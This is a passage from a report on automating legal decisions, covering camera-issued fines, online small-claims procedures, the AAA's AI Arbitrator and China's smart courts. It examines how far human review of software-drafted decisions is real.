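The NRMA, an Australian motoring organisation, recommends the third remedy for New South Wales. Forty per cent of the people it surveyed wrongly thought the driver and the passenger would both be fined.

Cameras can also raise the average penalty for an offence without any change in the law. Seatbelt fines in New South Wales rose from about 5,400 in one year to 132,755 in the next, mostly because of the cameras. If people wore their belts about as often in both years, an offence became about 25 times as likely to lead to a fine, and the average penalty per offence rose by the same factor even if the fine stayed at A$423. Parliament may have considered a large fine necessary when police caught few offenders, and might choose a smaller one now that cameras catch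 so many. Warner described the same change in Western Australia: "Nobody's changed any laws, (but now) we're enforcing at scale."

A stakes threshold applied to each fine separately would not account for the combined effect of several fines. A driver who tucks the belt under one arm on the way to work every day could get five fines before the first letter arrives. The driver would then owe A$2,750 and might lose their licence. Reviewers could judge all five photographs correctly without noticing that the fines were adding up, because each reviewer decides whether one photograph shows an offence. The Dutch fines for uninsured mopeds added up in the same way.

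To deal with this, an agency could have a person look at the driver's whole record before a second or third fine takes effect. Software can easily count fines, and far fewer drivers reach that point than appear in flagged photographs, so the extra work would probably be small. The agency could instead treat all offences committed before the first notice arrives as a single offence. That would need no human judgement and would help drivers who never ask for a review.

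### Less review, different risks

In the Netherlands, one officer checks each speed camera photograph. Dutch vehicle keepers contest traffic fines about as often as drivers in Western Australia contest seatbelt fines. But Dutch prosecutors annulled only about 2% of all fines in 2023, roughly half the share that Western Australia withdrew, even though Western Australia uses at least two reviewers.

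This does not mean that one Dutch officer is more accurate than two Australians. A speed camera measures speed, whereas a person has to judge whether a seatbelt is in the right position. The Dutch figures also cover many other traffic offences, and both countries cancel some fines out of leniency. However many people review the fines, the number later cancelled also depends on how hard the question is and how fair the penalty is.

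The riskiest automation in the Dutch system is the surcharges for late payment, which come after the photograph. The officer's check at the start doesn't protect people from them, because the offence may be real. In Victoria and Queensland, too, the careful review the auditors described ends when the fine is sent. Separate enforcement systems determine what happens to people who then fail to pay.

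Finland's charge for uninsured vehicles removes the initial check as well. There is no photograph to misread, so the main risks are that the official registers are wrong or that the owner does not understand the letter inviting an explanation. A camera programme that automated its fines could misread the photograph and would also depend on the driver to notice and object.

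## What do online small-claims systems show?

Small claims are harder to automate than traffic fines, even when the sums are similar, because every mistake costs one of the parties money. Courts have still moved many small claims online, because software can take over the early stages of a claim without deciding who is right.

1. **Intake.** Someone describes a problem, and the system turns it into a claim with a named defendant, a sum and a reason.
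2. **Negotiation.** The parties exchange offers, sometimes with a mediator's help.
3. **Uncontested judgment.** The defendant admits the debt or does not answer, and the court makes an order.
4. **Contested judgment.** The defendant disputes the claim, and someone weighs the evidence and decides.

The table shows how far software goes in five systems.

| System | Latest stage at which software does much of the work | Who decides a contested case |
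|---|---|---|
| Civil Resolution Tribunal, British Columbia | Intake | A tribunal member |
| Online money claims, England and Wales | Intake and the exchange of offers | A judge |
| European order for payment | Uncontested judgment, if the national court chooses | A judge in ordinary proceedings |
| Estonia's semi-automated procedure | Uncontested judgment | A judge |
| AI Arbitrator, United States | Contested judgment, as a draft | A human arbitrator, who can change the draft |

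In none of the five does software alone decide a contested case.

Mistakes at intake are the hardest to see. If a tenant wrongly concludes from an online questionnaire that they have no case, they give up, and the loss never appears in court statistics. Negotiation is safer because nothing happens unless both sides agree. In blind bidding, for example, each party privately enters the figure it would settle for. If the claimant would accept $600 and the defendant would pay $700, the software settles the case at $650. If the figures don't overlap, neither party learns the other's. The main risk is that someone who doesn't know what a court would award settles for too little.

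### British Columbia and England

British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal opened in 2016 as an online alternative to court. According to its *2024/2025 Annual Report* (2025), it now covers six kinds of dispute, including small claims under C$5,000, and handles about 8,800 disputes a year in total. People start with a free online guide, where they answer plain-language questions and get legal information and template letters. If they file a claim, the parties can negotiate, and a case manager may help them settle. If they don't settle, a tribunal member decides, usually from written submissions.

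The Civil Resolution Tribunal surveys participants every month. Its *Participant Survey* (2026) for August describes satisfaction as strong in most areas and says the tribunal is trying to cope with a high volume of claims and work faster. But only 28 people responded, compared with 56 in April. At 8,800 disputes a year, 28 responses is fewer than four per 100 monthly disputes. Defendants who never took part in their case are also unlikely to fill in the survey.

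In the favourable comments that the tribunal selected, participants liked being able to do everything from home. They also praised the telephone support and a polite, well-informed case manager, so part of what they valued in this online system was the staff.

England and Wales have a similar service for money claims. The claimant fills in an online form, and the defendant can use the same service to admit the debt, offer to pay in instalments or dispute the claim. If the defendant misses the deadline, the claimant can ask for judgment by default. Disputed small claims normally go to a short telephone mediation and then, if necessary, to a judge.

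The idea of online small-claims systems goes back to Lord Briggs's 2016 review of the civil courts. Briggs (2026) recalled in a speech that people with modest claims could not justify the cost of a lawyer. The review proposed an online court with automated triage to help them turn a grievance into a claim that the court and their opponent could understand, but it left the judgment to people.

The Ministry of Justice's *Civil justice statistics quarterly* for October to December 2025 reports that the median time for a small claim to reach trial in England was 6.4 weeks shorter than a year earlier, although the number of county court claims had been growing. This weakens the argument that only an AI judge could shorten waiting times, though one year's improvement does not prove that the courts can keep up.

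### Orders in cases that nobody contests

The European order for payment, which the EU created in 2006, works like the national orders for payment but covers undisputed debts owed by someone in another member state. The debt can be of any size. The creditor fills in a standard form, and the court checks whether it meets the requirements and whether the claim "appears to be founded". Article 8 of the regulation allows this check to be automated, and under the preamble a judge need not carry it out. The order comes with a notice that the court has not verified the creditor's information. The defendant then has 30 days to object and need not give reasons.

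Courts find this kind of case easiest to automate because the procedure removes most of what a judge would do. The claim is for a fixed sum, so nobody has to assess damages. The form divides the facts into fields that software can read. No witness gives evidence, and anyone who disagrees can leave the procedure by returning another form. Creditors who file thousands of similar claims also benefit from a standard format and can adapt their software to it.

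But the examination under Article 8 involves more than checking that the form is complete. Software that can check the interest calculation still cannot tell from a description of an invoice whether the seller delivered the goods. In 2019 the EU Court of Justice considered two claims by Bondora, an Estonian lender, against borrowers in Spain. It held that a court may ask the creditor for more information about the contract to fulfil its duty to check for unfair terms, even if the borrower has not objected. A program that reads only the standard form could not carry out that check.

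### What a defendant's silence reveals

The law can treat a defendant's silence as consent to an order, but silence is evidence that the debt exists only to the extent that people with a good defence respond more often than people who owe the money.

The table shows what share of unanswered claims would be wrong under different assumptions about who responds. It uses the 6% response rate in Los Angeles debt cases and a hypothetical in which 10% of all claims are wrong, for example because the debt is too old or belongs to someone else.

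| Who responds | Share of unanswered claims that are wrong |
|---|---|
| Only people who are wrongly sued | 4.3% |
| People who are wrongly sued, five times as often as others | 8.4% |
| Both groups equally often | 10% |
| People who are wrongly sued, half as often as others | 10.3% |

Even if everyone who responded had a good defence, 4.3% of unanswered claims would still be wrong, compared with 10% of all claims. Under the more modest assumption in the second row, the two shares would be almost the same.

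The situation in the last row can arise from a single mistake that both makes a claim wrong and prevents a response. A company that has bought a list of old debts may have the wrong person's details or an address from years ago. The claim then goes to an address where the defendant doesn't live, and nobody answers.

A defendant's silence would be stronger evidence that the money is owed if wrongly sued people usually objected. If 90% of them did, along with 10% of those who owed the money, only about 1.2% of the unanswered claims would be wrong. A court that wants to rely on silence therefore has to find out whether defendants receive and understand its letters.

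In the Los Angeles audit, no defendant had responded, even in cases with defects serious enough for refusal. Defendants in those cases could have challenged the claims, although a legal defect does not always mean that the person owes nothing.

Software could help with some of these defects because it checks dates and sums well. A court could let software return a defective request to the creditor without human approval, but require a person to approve an order against someone who has not answered. Current procedures often make it easiest for software to issue the order instead.

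### Estonia's "robot judge"

The often-cited story that Estonia let AI judge small claims comes from a March 2019 *Wired* article. The World Economic Forum's *Estonia is building a 'robot judge' to help clear a legal backlog* (2019) repeated the article's claim that the Ministry of Justice had asked Ott Velsberg, the government's chief data officer, to design an AI judge. The software would analyse the documents and reach a decision, which a human judge could revise. Legal Cheek's *Baltic nation's justice officials call on services of 28-year-old AI whizz* added that the software would handle claims under €7,000 and that its decisions could be appealed to a human judge.

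The Estonian Ministry of Justice denied this in February 2022. Its *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022) calls the article misleading and says the public sector had never had such a project, "or even an ambition" to start one. The ministry was looking for ways to automate procedural steps and reduce the courts' administrative work, but was not developing AI to replace judges in small claims or any other cases.

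Estonia's courts have used semi-automated procedures for small claims since 2006, long before the *Wired* article. The AI Justice Atlas' *Estonia* (2026) describes the current version, in which a computer issues orders in claims of up to €8,000 using information the parties supply. This is much closer to the order for payment than to a trial by machine.

The distinction between issuing payment orders and deciding disputes matters because the two require different evidence. Twenty years of computer-generated payment orders may show that software can process forms reliably, but they provide very little evidence about whether it could decide between a landlord and a tenant who give different accounts of a damaged floor.

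### The AI Arbitrator: how a case proceeds

The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit organisation that runs private dispute resolution, has gone further. Its AI Arbitrator drafts decisions in contested cases. It handles disputes between two parties who rely entirely on documents, so there are no live witnesses. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) and its webpage *AI Arbitrator* describe the process:

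1. The claimant files a claim online and pays $2,500.
2. The respondent has ten business days to agree to the process and may send a short response.
3. The parties take turns to submit arguments and evidence, with ten business days for each submission. The AI summarises the material, and the parties check that it has understood them.
4. The AI summarises the whole case, including a timeline and the main issues, and both parties comment.
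5. A human arbitrator, whom the AI has selected from the AAA's list, reviews and edits the issues. The AI then analyses each issue, and the arbitrator can give feedback on the analysis.
6. The AI drafts the decision, called an award. The arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of it before signing.

The AAA says the process is 20–25% faster than its usual one and costs at least 35% less. Software can shorten the work at the end, but the parties still need time to find their documents, which helps explain why the process isn't faster still. Their deadlines can take up 40 business days before they comment on the AI's summary of the case. The arbitrator then normally has to issue the award within five business days of the comment stage.

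These early estimates also can hardly have come from many completed cases. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), a law firm's article, repeated nearly the same savings in May but noted that the AI Arbitrator had produced no awards as of March. The estimates also measure speed and cost, which can both improve while decisions get worse.

### Who agrees, and who decides?

Both parties have to agree to use the AI Arbitrator, and Quinn Emanuel gives this as one reason for its slow start. If a respondent refuses but the contract requires AAA arbitration, the case goes to the AAA's ordinary process. Unlike in an order for payment, a respondent's silence is not enough to start the AI process. But once both sides have agreed, the case continues even if one stops sending documents.

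The protection is weaker when someone agrees in advance. A builder and a developer may negotiate over an arbitration clause, but a homeowner might sign a standard contract without noticing the clause. The American Arbitration Association has begun asking whether a party is a homeowner, according to its *Release Notes* of July 2026, so some parties may not be businesses.

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) describes the human role with different emphasis in different places. Its webpage says that a human arbitrator always decides the outcome. Under the rules, however, the parties consent to let the AI make a "preliminary decision". The AAA's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025), the version in force at launch, had the arbitrator "reviewing, validating, and finalizing" that decision. By February 2026 the wording also included revising it as needed. Both versions clearly give the arbitrator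 formal power to change the AI's decision, but they don't show how often arbitrators use it.

The parties cannot easily tell whether the arbitrator examined everything and agreed with the AI's draft award or simply approved it. They see the AI's summaries of the case, but not its analysis of the issues or the draft itself. The law firm Travers Smith suggests that parties would want to know whether human review had confirmed or overturned the AI's decision. The AAA could address this by publishing how often arbitrators change the winner or the amount awarded, separately from corrections to the wording.

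Faults in the software can also weaken review. The July release notes list problems the AAA had fixed:

- Arbitrators could move on to the amount of the award before completing the required feedback on the key issues.
- The software could use its analysis of an issue in determining the award before that analysis was complete.
- New cases defaulted to a binding award, although the parties could choose an advisory one.

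One remaining fault could make a page state that the claimant had not submitted a position statement when they had. The AAA asked users who saw this to contact it so it could check what the arbitrator had received. The notes contain no sign that any of these faults affected an award, and the AAA deserves credit for publishing them. But the first two faults involved steps that are supposed to make human review meaningful, and an arbitrator's signature alone would not have revealed either.

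Courts may eventually have to say how much human involvement an arbitral award needs. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* describes a decision in Canada that set aside an award because of over-reliance on AI. It also discusses how anyone could detect such reliance when the award contains no obvious errors, such as invented cases. A record of the draft and the arbitrator's changes would be a good start.

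### From construction to commercial disputes

The AAA planned to extend the AI Arbitrator before the first case began.

| Date | Scope |
|---|---|
| 17 September 2025 | The AAA announces the tool for documents-only construction cases and plans wider use in 2026 |
| 3 November 2025 | The tool becomes available for two-party, documents-only construction cases |
| 4 March 2026 | The AAA announces a simulator that predicts the outcome of a construction dispute from one party's submissions |
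| After mid-May 2026 | The AI Arbitrator also accepts documents-only commercial cases |

The American Arbitration Association says in *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) that a narrow start allowed it to test the system's accuracy and oversight. It had trained the AI on its own construction awards and on examples labelled by experts. Good results in construction would not prove that the AI works equally well in other commercial disputes, which can involve different contracts and evidence.

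During negotiation, a company can enter its side of a dispute into the simulator and get a simulated decision to help it decide whether to settle. The American Arbitration Association (2026) presents the result as information, and it is not binding. It could still affect many cases that never reach an arbitrator. Because the prediction uses only one party's material, it may also make that party overconfident.

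The AI Arbitrator does not have a stakes threshold in the usual sense, because its rules do not state a maximum sum. *International Arbitration* (February 2026), by the law firm Akin, nevertheless describes it as limited to low-value cases. The published limits restrict it to two-party disputes over money that can be decided on documents alone, and binding awards are unavailable in California. These limits exclude some kinds of difficulty, but a $5 million dispute could satisfy all of them.

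The fee creates a minimum claim size instead. A business with a $5,000 claim would have to pay half that amount to start a case, and someone owed $500 would not use the service. The fee covers both administration and the human arbitrator. For a private provider that wanted to offer something similar for very small claims, the arbitrator would be an obvious cost to cut.

### When claimants have AI too

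Claimants can now use AI to prepare cases they would once have abandoned. In 2025 the regulator of solicitors in England and Wales authorised Garfield, a law firm that uses AI to help businesses recover small unpaid debts in court. General chatbots can help too. *Artificial intelligence could become the preferred judge of minor disputes* (So, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Vos thinks almost every small business and person without a lawyer now uses AI.

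Making claims cheaper to bring can help people with valid claims. A plumber whose customer refuses to pay $300 may have a good case but no affordable way to bring it. But lower costs also change which cases reach the court. Suppose bringing a claim costs $200, and claimants recover half of what they ask for on average. A claim is then worth bringing only if it exceeds $400. If AI lowers the cost to $50, claims above $100 become worthwhile.

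Suppose contesting a claim takes $150 worth of a defendant's time and worry, even if they are certain to win. Before AI, every claim was large enough to be worth contesting. Now someone who receives a mistaken claim for $120 would do better to pay it. Smaller claims could therefore lower the contest rate without being any more accurate.

If defendants also use AI, they may contest a larger share of claims, leaving the court with more disputes to decide. Suppose a court receives 100,000 claims a year and defendants contest 8%, leaving 8,000 disputes. If both the number of claims and the share contested double, the court will have 32,000. Lord Briggs foresees a similar problem. Burges Salmon's *AI and the civil justice system* summarises the concern that judges cannot deal with claims as fast as AI can generate them, and reports that Briggs considers it "inevitable" that courts will use AI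 to increase their own productivity.

Some judges already use AI. Burges Salmon cites a 2025 tax case in which the tribunal judge acknowledged using it to produce the decision. The judge was ruling on a procedural application from written documents alone and did not have to decide whether anyone was telling the truth.

### Should AI decide simple disputes?

Several senior English judges think AI could do more than help with paperwork. Janes (2026), in *High Court Judge Says AI Could Be Used In Simple Cases*, reports that Joanna Smith, a High Court judge, told a conference in June there was "definitely scope" for AI in decision-making, giving straightforward traffic and parking disputes as examples. In February, Vos suggested that AI might one day become people's preferred way of resolving minor disputes.

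Parking disputes are a plausible place to begin because they involve small sums and raise the same questions repeatedly. But even a legally simple case can depend on a disputed fact. If a driver says that a sign was hidden behind a tree, someone has to decide whether to believe the driver before applying the rule about signs. In England, the other party is often a private parking company, which may have brought many similar claims and know much better than the driver what evidence to include.

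Dame Victoria Sharp, president of the King's Bench Division of the High Court, is more cautious. The Justice Gap's *Senior judge warns of dangers of 'gradual drift' towards AI justice* (2026) reports her concerns about judicial bias, invented case law and fake evidence. Forging evidence once took specialist skill, but an ordinary litigant may now be able to do it.

This is especially a problem for the documents-only cases that seem best suited to AI. Without witnesses, no one has to judge how a person behaves under questioning, but the decision depends more on whether the documents are genuine. A driver could generate a convincing photograph of an overgrown sign, and a parking company could alter the date on a real photograph. A human judge might miss the forgery too, but in a hearing the judge could at least ask who took the photograph and where they were standing.

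Sharp also warns that relying on a small number of AI systems could compromise judicial independence (Legal Futures, *Senior judge warns AI could compromise judicial independence*). If every court used the same model, its supplier could change how thousands of cases were decided by releasing an update, without any change in the law. When judges disagree on a question, the result is unfair to some litigants, but it gives appeal courts a reason to look at the question. A single model that misread a common parking contract might make the same mistake in every case, and few drivers would pay to appeal a $100 dispute.

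## What do China's smart courts show?

China bars its courts from letting AI decide any case, however small, but in some courts software reads the file, suggests questions for the hearing and drafts the judgment. China therefore offers little evidence about where to set a stakes threshold, but a good deal about what happens to human review when judges must make every decision themselves but see the software's proposal first.

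### From scanned files to drafted judgments

*Smart courts, smart justice?*, a dissertation, traces the automation of China's courts from 2013. Courts first built up the records that later software would need, including a national database of judgments. The database now holds more than 160 million documents, according to *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025). In April 2017 the Supreme People's Court called on all courts to build "smart courts". An official report in 2020 found that 93% of courts had digitised core functions such as case files and archives (China Brief, *Automation and Digitalization of Justice in China's Smart Court Systems*).

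The main systems since then differ in which cases they cover and how much the software produces.

| System | Cases | What the software produces | What the judge does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet courts, from 2017 | Disputes that arise online | Online filing, evidence exchange and hearings, with prompts to the parties | Hears and decides the case |
| System 206 in Shanghai, in development from 2017 | Criminal cases | Evidence checks, similar cases, predicted sentences | Decides the verdict and sentence |
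| Xiao Zhi in Hangzhou, from 2019 | Mainly bank loans and other simple financial disputes | Procedural announcements, questions, analysis of evidence, draft documents | Presides over the hearing and decides |
| Shenzhen's AI trial system, from 2024 | Civil, administrative and criminal cases | Filing checks, organised files, hearing outlines, draft judgments | Confirms the key facts, chooses the outcome, edits the draft |

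Hangzhou opened the first internet court in August 2017, and Beijing and Guangzhou followed in 2018. CGTN's *How China leverages technology to empower the judiciary in the digital age*, a state-media report, says the three courts handled 70,635 cases in 2023 and held nearly all their hearings remotely. Courthouse News described a 2019 demonstration for journalists in which an "AI judge" with an on-screen avatar prompted the parties to present their cases. The demonstration showed software managing the order of a hearing, not deciding who wins.

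### Ten loan cases in under an hour

Xiao Zhi, or "Little Wisdom", is an AI assistant that a district court in Hangzhou introduced in September 2019. It works within Phoenix, a system that Zhejiang province's courts developed for bank loan disputes. The courts were receiving about 120,000 of these disputes a year, a tenth of all their cases.

The court launched version 3.0 in September 2021. 浙江法治报 (2021), the province's legal newspaper, reported that a judge using Xiao Zhi heard ten cases together in less than an hour, whereas separate hearings would have taken two days. Xiao Zhi prompted the parties to confirm their identities, present their evidence and give their answers. The same bank had brought all ten cases, the facts were simple, and the same law applied to each.

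The hearing took less than six minutes per borrower. Much of the time saved came from combining the cases, which a judge could have done without AI. Combining them also creates a risk of the correlated errors described earlier. If the judge overlooks an unfair term in the bank's standard contract, all ten borrowers lose.

English-language accounts have made Xiao Zhi sound more independent than this. DW's account of ten borrowers, one judge and a decision in 30 minutes may refer to an earlier hearing. Ferrari and colleagues cite DW but describe the ten cases as one. They also repeat another article's claim that a "Robojudge" can itself decide e-commerce and copyright disputes. Nothing in the local newspaper's report supports that claim, and such decisions would break the Supreme People's Court's rules.

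Version 3.0 also lets the parties take part at different times. A borrower can log in after work, and Xiao Zhi will guide them through giving their answer and evidence. This could help people who would otherwise miss a hearing, though they would be responding to a program and could not tell from a judge's reaction which points mattered.

*A full-process intelligent trial system for smart court* (Wei, Kuang and Sun, 2022), by researchers from Zhejiang University, Alibaba and the province's high court, describes a more ambitious design. The proposed software extracts the facts from the file and checks whether the pieces of evidence are consistent with each other. During the hearing, it asks procedural questions in a fixed order and generates factual questions from what the parties have just said. It then predicts the judgment, using a neural network that incorporates legal rules written as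 formal logic, and drafts the text. The judge only presides and accepts or rejects the prediction. The paper is a proposal, so it does not show that judges use every part.

Zhejiang has since developed a language model called LegalMind. According to EHangzhou (2025), the city government's English-language site, senior civil judges from 11 cities mapped out how they decide each type of case, and developers used these maps to train the model to imitate the judges. The site also reports that civil cases in Hangzhou can now take about 20 minutes to resolve. This can hardly be the time from filing to judgment, since Zhejiang's courts took an average of 49 days to close a financial case in 2023 (浙江法治报, 2024). The number of new cases had also fallen by 11.5%, which would have shortened the wait even without better software.

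### Shenzhen's trial system

The Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court launched its own system on 28 June 2024. Shenzhen Government Online mentioned common civil and commercial cases at the time. By May 2025 the system also covered criminal cases, according to a briefing for Hong Kong's legislature, 立法會秘書處's *深圳市使用人工智能輔助政務情況* (2025). A case goes through four main stages:

1. The software checks whether a new claim meets the requirements for registration.
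2. It organises the documents in the file so that the judge can find information faster.
3. It analyses the case, shows the judge relevant rules and prepares an outline for the hearing.
4. It points out doubtful matters for the judge to settle. The judge confirms the key information and decides the outcome, and the software drafts a judgment to match.

Another module monitors each stage and warns of possible problems. The judge is responsible for reviewing and correcting the software's work throughout.

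Some judges say the system makes them more thorough. Fu Luqi, a senior judge, described a case in which it flagged inconsistencies in loan agreements and interest rates, which led to further questions at the hearing. Newsgd's *China's local judicial systems embrace AI to improve efficiency* reports that this helped settle a long-running dispute in a single session.

By March 2025 the system had helped draft 160,000 judgments and other court decisions. Shenzhen's courts handle about 700,000 cases a year, so they would have dealt with roughly 525,000 in those nine months. If each decision came from a different case, the system helped draft decisions in about 30% of cases.

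In spring 2026 the court said the system would spread to dozens more cities, according to Zheng's *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster*. The expansion has been slow so far. AsiaNews' *In Shenzhen, AI improves court performance by 50 per cent* (2026) counted 23 courts in 11 provinces in May. 百姓关注's *深圳建成全球首个AI辅助审判系统* (2026), a Chinese news post, gave the same number in September and described these courts as still testing the system. However, the Supreme People's Court has built the system's functions into the case-handling platform that all Chinese courts share, so more courts could use them without developing their own software.

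### A ban on AI decisions at any level of stakes

The Supreme People's Court drew the formal line in December 2022. Article 5 of its *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) states that AI "shall not make judicial decision substituting for the judge in any case", however far the technology advances. Judges may use AI results only for reference, and responsibility stays with whoever makes the decision. Users may also refuse AI assistance or stop using it at any time.

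The rule makes no exception for small claims or minor offences, so a judge has to decide a dispute over an unpaid phone bill as well as a murder case. This is stricter than the European order for payment, which lets a court automate the examination of an uncontested claim of any size.

The same Opinions encourage courts to develop AI that drafts legal documents and warns when a judgment departs from the usual standards. So they restrict who makes the decision but hardly limit how much of the work software may do beforehand.

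Officials have repeated the ban since then. Zhang Jun, president of the Supreme People's Court, told the national legislature in March 2026 that AI must remain "assistive" and that only judges can bear judicial responsibility (Caixin, *Two Sessions*, 2026). The Shenzhen court published guidelines in April that bar AI from issuing rulings or final decisions. The Supreme People's Court issued a separate document in September, but it covers lawsuits about AI, such as those over deepfakes, and so does not change the ban (Lv, *China's Top Court Issues First AI Judicial Ruling Guidance*, 2026).

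In November 2026 the Supreme People's Court consulted legislators, lawyers, academics and government departments on new draft Opinions about AI-assisted trials. The court's report of the meetings, 最高人民法院's *法官主导、技术辅助、提质增效* (2026), says participants agreed that judges must lead and that courts must never pursue efficiency at the expense of quality. Suggestions included testing systems before use, monitoring them during use and evaluating them afterwards; putting the prohibitions in a separate chapter; and consulting more front-line judges. Until the court adopts a new text, the 2022 Opinions remain the main national rule.

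### How much time does a judge have?

Judges in Shenzhen handled an average of 744 cases each in 2025, 249 more than in 2024. The table converts caseloads into minutes per case, assuming a judge works 250 eight-hour days a year and spends all that time on cases.

| | Cases per judge | Minutes per case |
|---|---|---|
| National average, 2024 | 354 | 339 |
| Shenzhen, 2024 | 495 | 242 |
| Shenzhen, 2025 | 744 | 161 |

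If meetings, training and leave take up a quarter of the year, the 2025 figure falls to about two hours, in which the judge has to read the file, hold any hearing, reach a decision and check the draft. That is still far more than the four minutes court staff in Los Angeles spend on a request for default judgment, so the average alone does not show that judges in Shenzhen approve drafts without reading them.

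The increase from 2024 to 2025 is harder to explain. Newsgd reports that the system cut the time to prepare a document from an hour to less than five minutes. If this saved 55 minutes on every case, a judge who handled 495 cases in 2024 could have handled about 640 in 2025. To reach 744, the judge would have to save another 26 minutes per case. Faster reading, better-prepared hearings, overtime, simpler cases or more help from clerks could account for those 26 minutes, but so could less careful checking. The published figures don't show which of these contributed.

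Averages also don't show how judges divide their time among cases. If half of the cases were simple and took an hour each, judges could spend more than four hours on each of the others. That would be a good use of automation if the cases treated as simple really were simple.

How the judge uses the draft matters more than the minutes it saves. In Kunshan, a city in Jiangsu province, Judge Zhao Yating heard a case about whether a property management company had met its duty to keep people safe. CGTN reports that Zhao then used software to generate more than 70% of the draft judgment with one click. Judgments contain a lot of routine text, such as the parties' details and claims, so the software may have drafted much less than 70% of the decision itself. But Zhao said that the language and style still needed work, while "the reasoning and outcome are highly satisfactory", so the software had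 apparently proposed who should win.

In Shenzhen, by contrast, the judge should decide the outcome before the software writes the judgment. This order gives better protection because a judge who has already reached a view can notice when the draft contradicts it, whereas one who starts with a fluent draft needs a reason to reject it. Neither court has published how often judges change the outcome or reasoning that the software suggests.

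### The cost of disagreeing

Some courts also use software to make it harder for judges to depart from standard rulings. Luo's *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity* describes three such tools, drawing on fieldwork and official documents. One requires judges to search for similar cases, which an algorithm selects, before they rule. Another issues an alert when a draft judgment differs from earlier rulings or internal guidelines, and the judge must justify the difference to the court's leadership before continuing. The third drafts whole judgments from templates. Judges in one Jiangsu court told Luo that this amounted to "multiple-choice justice", with little room for their own views.

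A judge has to write a justification only when disagreeing with the software. If that took 30 minutes, it would use nearly a fifth of the 161 minutes available for an average case in Shenzhen. The judge would also have to draw a superior's attention to the disagreement. Judges may therefore keep the formal power to decide but have less incentive to use it, which is one way review can become nominal.

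Ferrari and colleagues describe an even stronger incentive in FaXin, a national legal AI model that the Supreme People's Court launched in 2024. They say that FaXin flags a judge's decision for supervisory review whenever it differs from the model's recommendation, and that the record counts towards the judge's performance review. Their source is a manuscript by other researchers, so the claim needs direct confirmation before anyone treats it as normal practice across China.

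These practices are hard to reconcile with the right to refuse AI. A judge whose court requires a search for similar cases cannot simply skip it. Ferrari and colleagues also find it unclear whether the parties to a case can object to the use of AI.

An alert could still prevent an obvious injustice, such as a judge awarding ten times the usual damages because of a misplaced decimal point. But it is a problem when the case really is unusual and the judge gives in to avoid trouble. A court could learn which happens more often by recording how judges respond to alerts and having independent judges re-examine a random sample of those cases.

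### Criminal cases

Work on System 206, Shanghai's AI system for criminal cases, began in 2017, two years before Xiao Zhi appeared. The system supports prosecutors and judges from the decision to detain a suspect through to sentencing, and officials expect to use it in every criminal case in the city. AI assistance in China therefore did not start with small civil disputes and move up to serious cases.

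The system compares a case with past verdicts and recommends a sentence. It considers more than 50 variables, such as the suspect's employment history and whether the victim has forgiven them. Wu and Lin studied its effects in *When Algorithms Meet Justice* (2026), using data from Shanghai's prosecution service. Cases with AI assistance took 23% less time. Judges accepted 75.8% of the sentences prosecutors recommended with the system's help and 65.6% of those recommended without it.

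The higher acceptance rate could mean that the recommendations were better. It could also mean that judges were looking at similar predictions, since the system serves both the officials who make recommendations and the judges who consider them. If so, their agreement is not an independent check on the case. Ferrari and colleagues, citing Wu and Lin's full study, also note that officials mostly used the system in simple, common cases. Such cases would probably be quicker and more predictable anyway, so the comparison may overstate the software's effect.

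A legally simple criminal case can still have high stakes. A routine theft, for example, might send someone to prison for three years. Shanghai's officials seem to have used the system most in easy cases, whatever the defendant stood to lose.

The prediction can also influence a case long before a judge sees it. In 87% of Chinese criminal cases, the defendant pleads guilty in return for leniency. Wu and Lin explain that a prosecutor might show the defendant a predicted sentence of three to five years and offer to recommend the lower end in exchange for a plea. The defendant may therefore have accepted a sentence before the judge reviews it. Defence lawyers have no access to the system and often do not know that the prosecutor has used it, so they cannot point out that the software has misread a fact or compared the case with the wrong ones.

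Wu and Lin also found that prosecutors who saw the recommended sentence first found it very hard to depart from it, even when the facts justified a different sentence. They suggest requiring judges to form an initial opinion before consulting the AI, and giving the defence access to the AI. The first suggestion resembles the order of work in Shenzhen's civil procedure. Both would use up some of the time that the software saves, but a few extra minutes are worth spending to avoid an extra year in prison.

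### Relief, uniformity or control?

Chinese officials present court AI partly as relief for overworked judges. In *China's court AI reaches every corner of justice system*, Chen reports an official claim that it has cut their workload by more than a third. The Blavatnik School of Government notes that Hainan's high court now produces judgments in half the time. The savings are plausible, because much of a judge's drafting is repetitive. In Shenzhen, however, the time saved seems to have gone into handling more cases. This helps people waiting for a judgment but leaves judges less time for each case.

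A second aim is uniformity. In *Fairness and justice through automation in China's smart courts*, Papagianneas and Junius (2023) analysed official policy documents and found a strong emphasis on applying rules and procedures consistently. In this view, automation makes courts fairer because people in the same position get the same treatment. They criticise other researchers for treating the loss of judges' discretion as a side effect when it may be part of the purpose. Consistency matters to a borrower whose neighbour won on an identical contract, but it also makes the same error more likely to recur across similar cases.

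The third interpretation is that the software helps senior officials control judges. Papagianneas (2023), in *Automating Intervention in Chinese Justice*, argues that it turns political supervision into a formal, lasting part of how courts work. Two systems that China Brief compares show how this can happen even when a court has other intentions:

- In Yibin, a city in Sichuan, judges were resisting supervision and senior officials worried that their guidance would look like interference. The court introduced a platform that alerts higher courts to certain cases and can freeze a case until the court's president approves its continuation.
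- In Jiangxi province, the high court built an assistant to reduce judges' workload. It sorts files, suggests similar cases and drafts documents, but it also records every decision along the way, and managers can use that record to supervise the judge.

Shanghai's courts went in the opposite direction from Jiangxi's. Their "digital court" began in 2023 by detecting flawed cases for supervisors and is now adding tools to help judges, according to the Shanghai High Court's procurement document *上海“数字法院”（二期）-数助办案子系统建设项目采购需求*. In both places, courts use the same digital record to assist judges and to supervise them, so a court that builds a system for one purpose has already done much of the work for the other.

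The best test of these interpretations is who receives an alert. A court that only wanted to help judges be consistent could show the alert only to the judge. If the judge must also justify the decision to a superior, the software has become a means of control. Superiors guided lower judges long before they had this software, but it makes supervision easier and more systematic. A digital record might also expose improper interference that would once have left no trace, if someone outside the hierarchy could read it.

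### Reliability of the evidence

Most of the impressive numbers come from the courts that built the systems.

| Type of evidence | Example | What it supports | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official figures | Cases per judge in Shenzhen | Judges are closing more cases | The court reports on its own system, without a comparison group |
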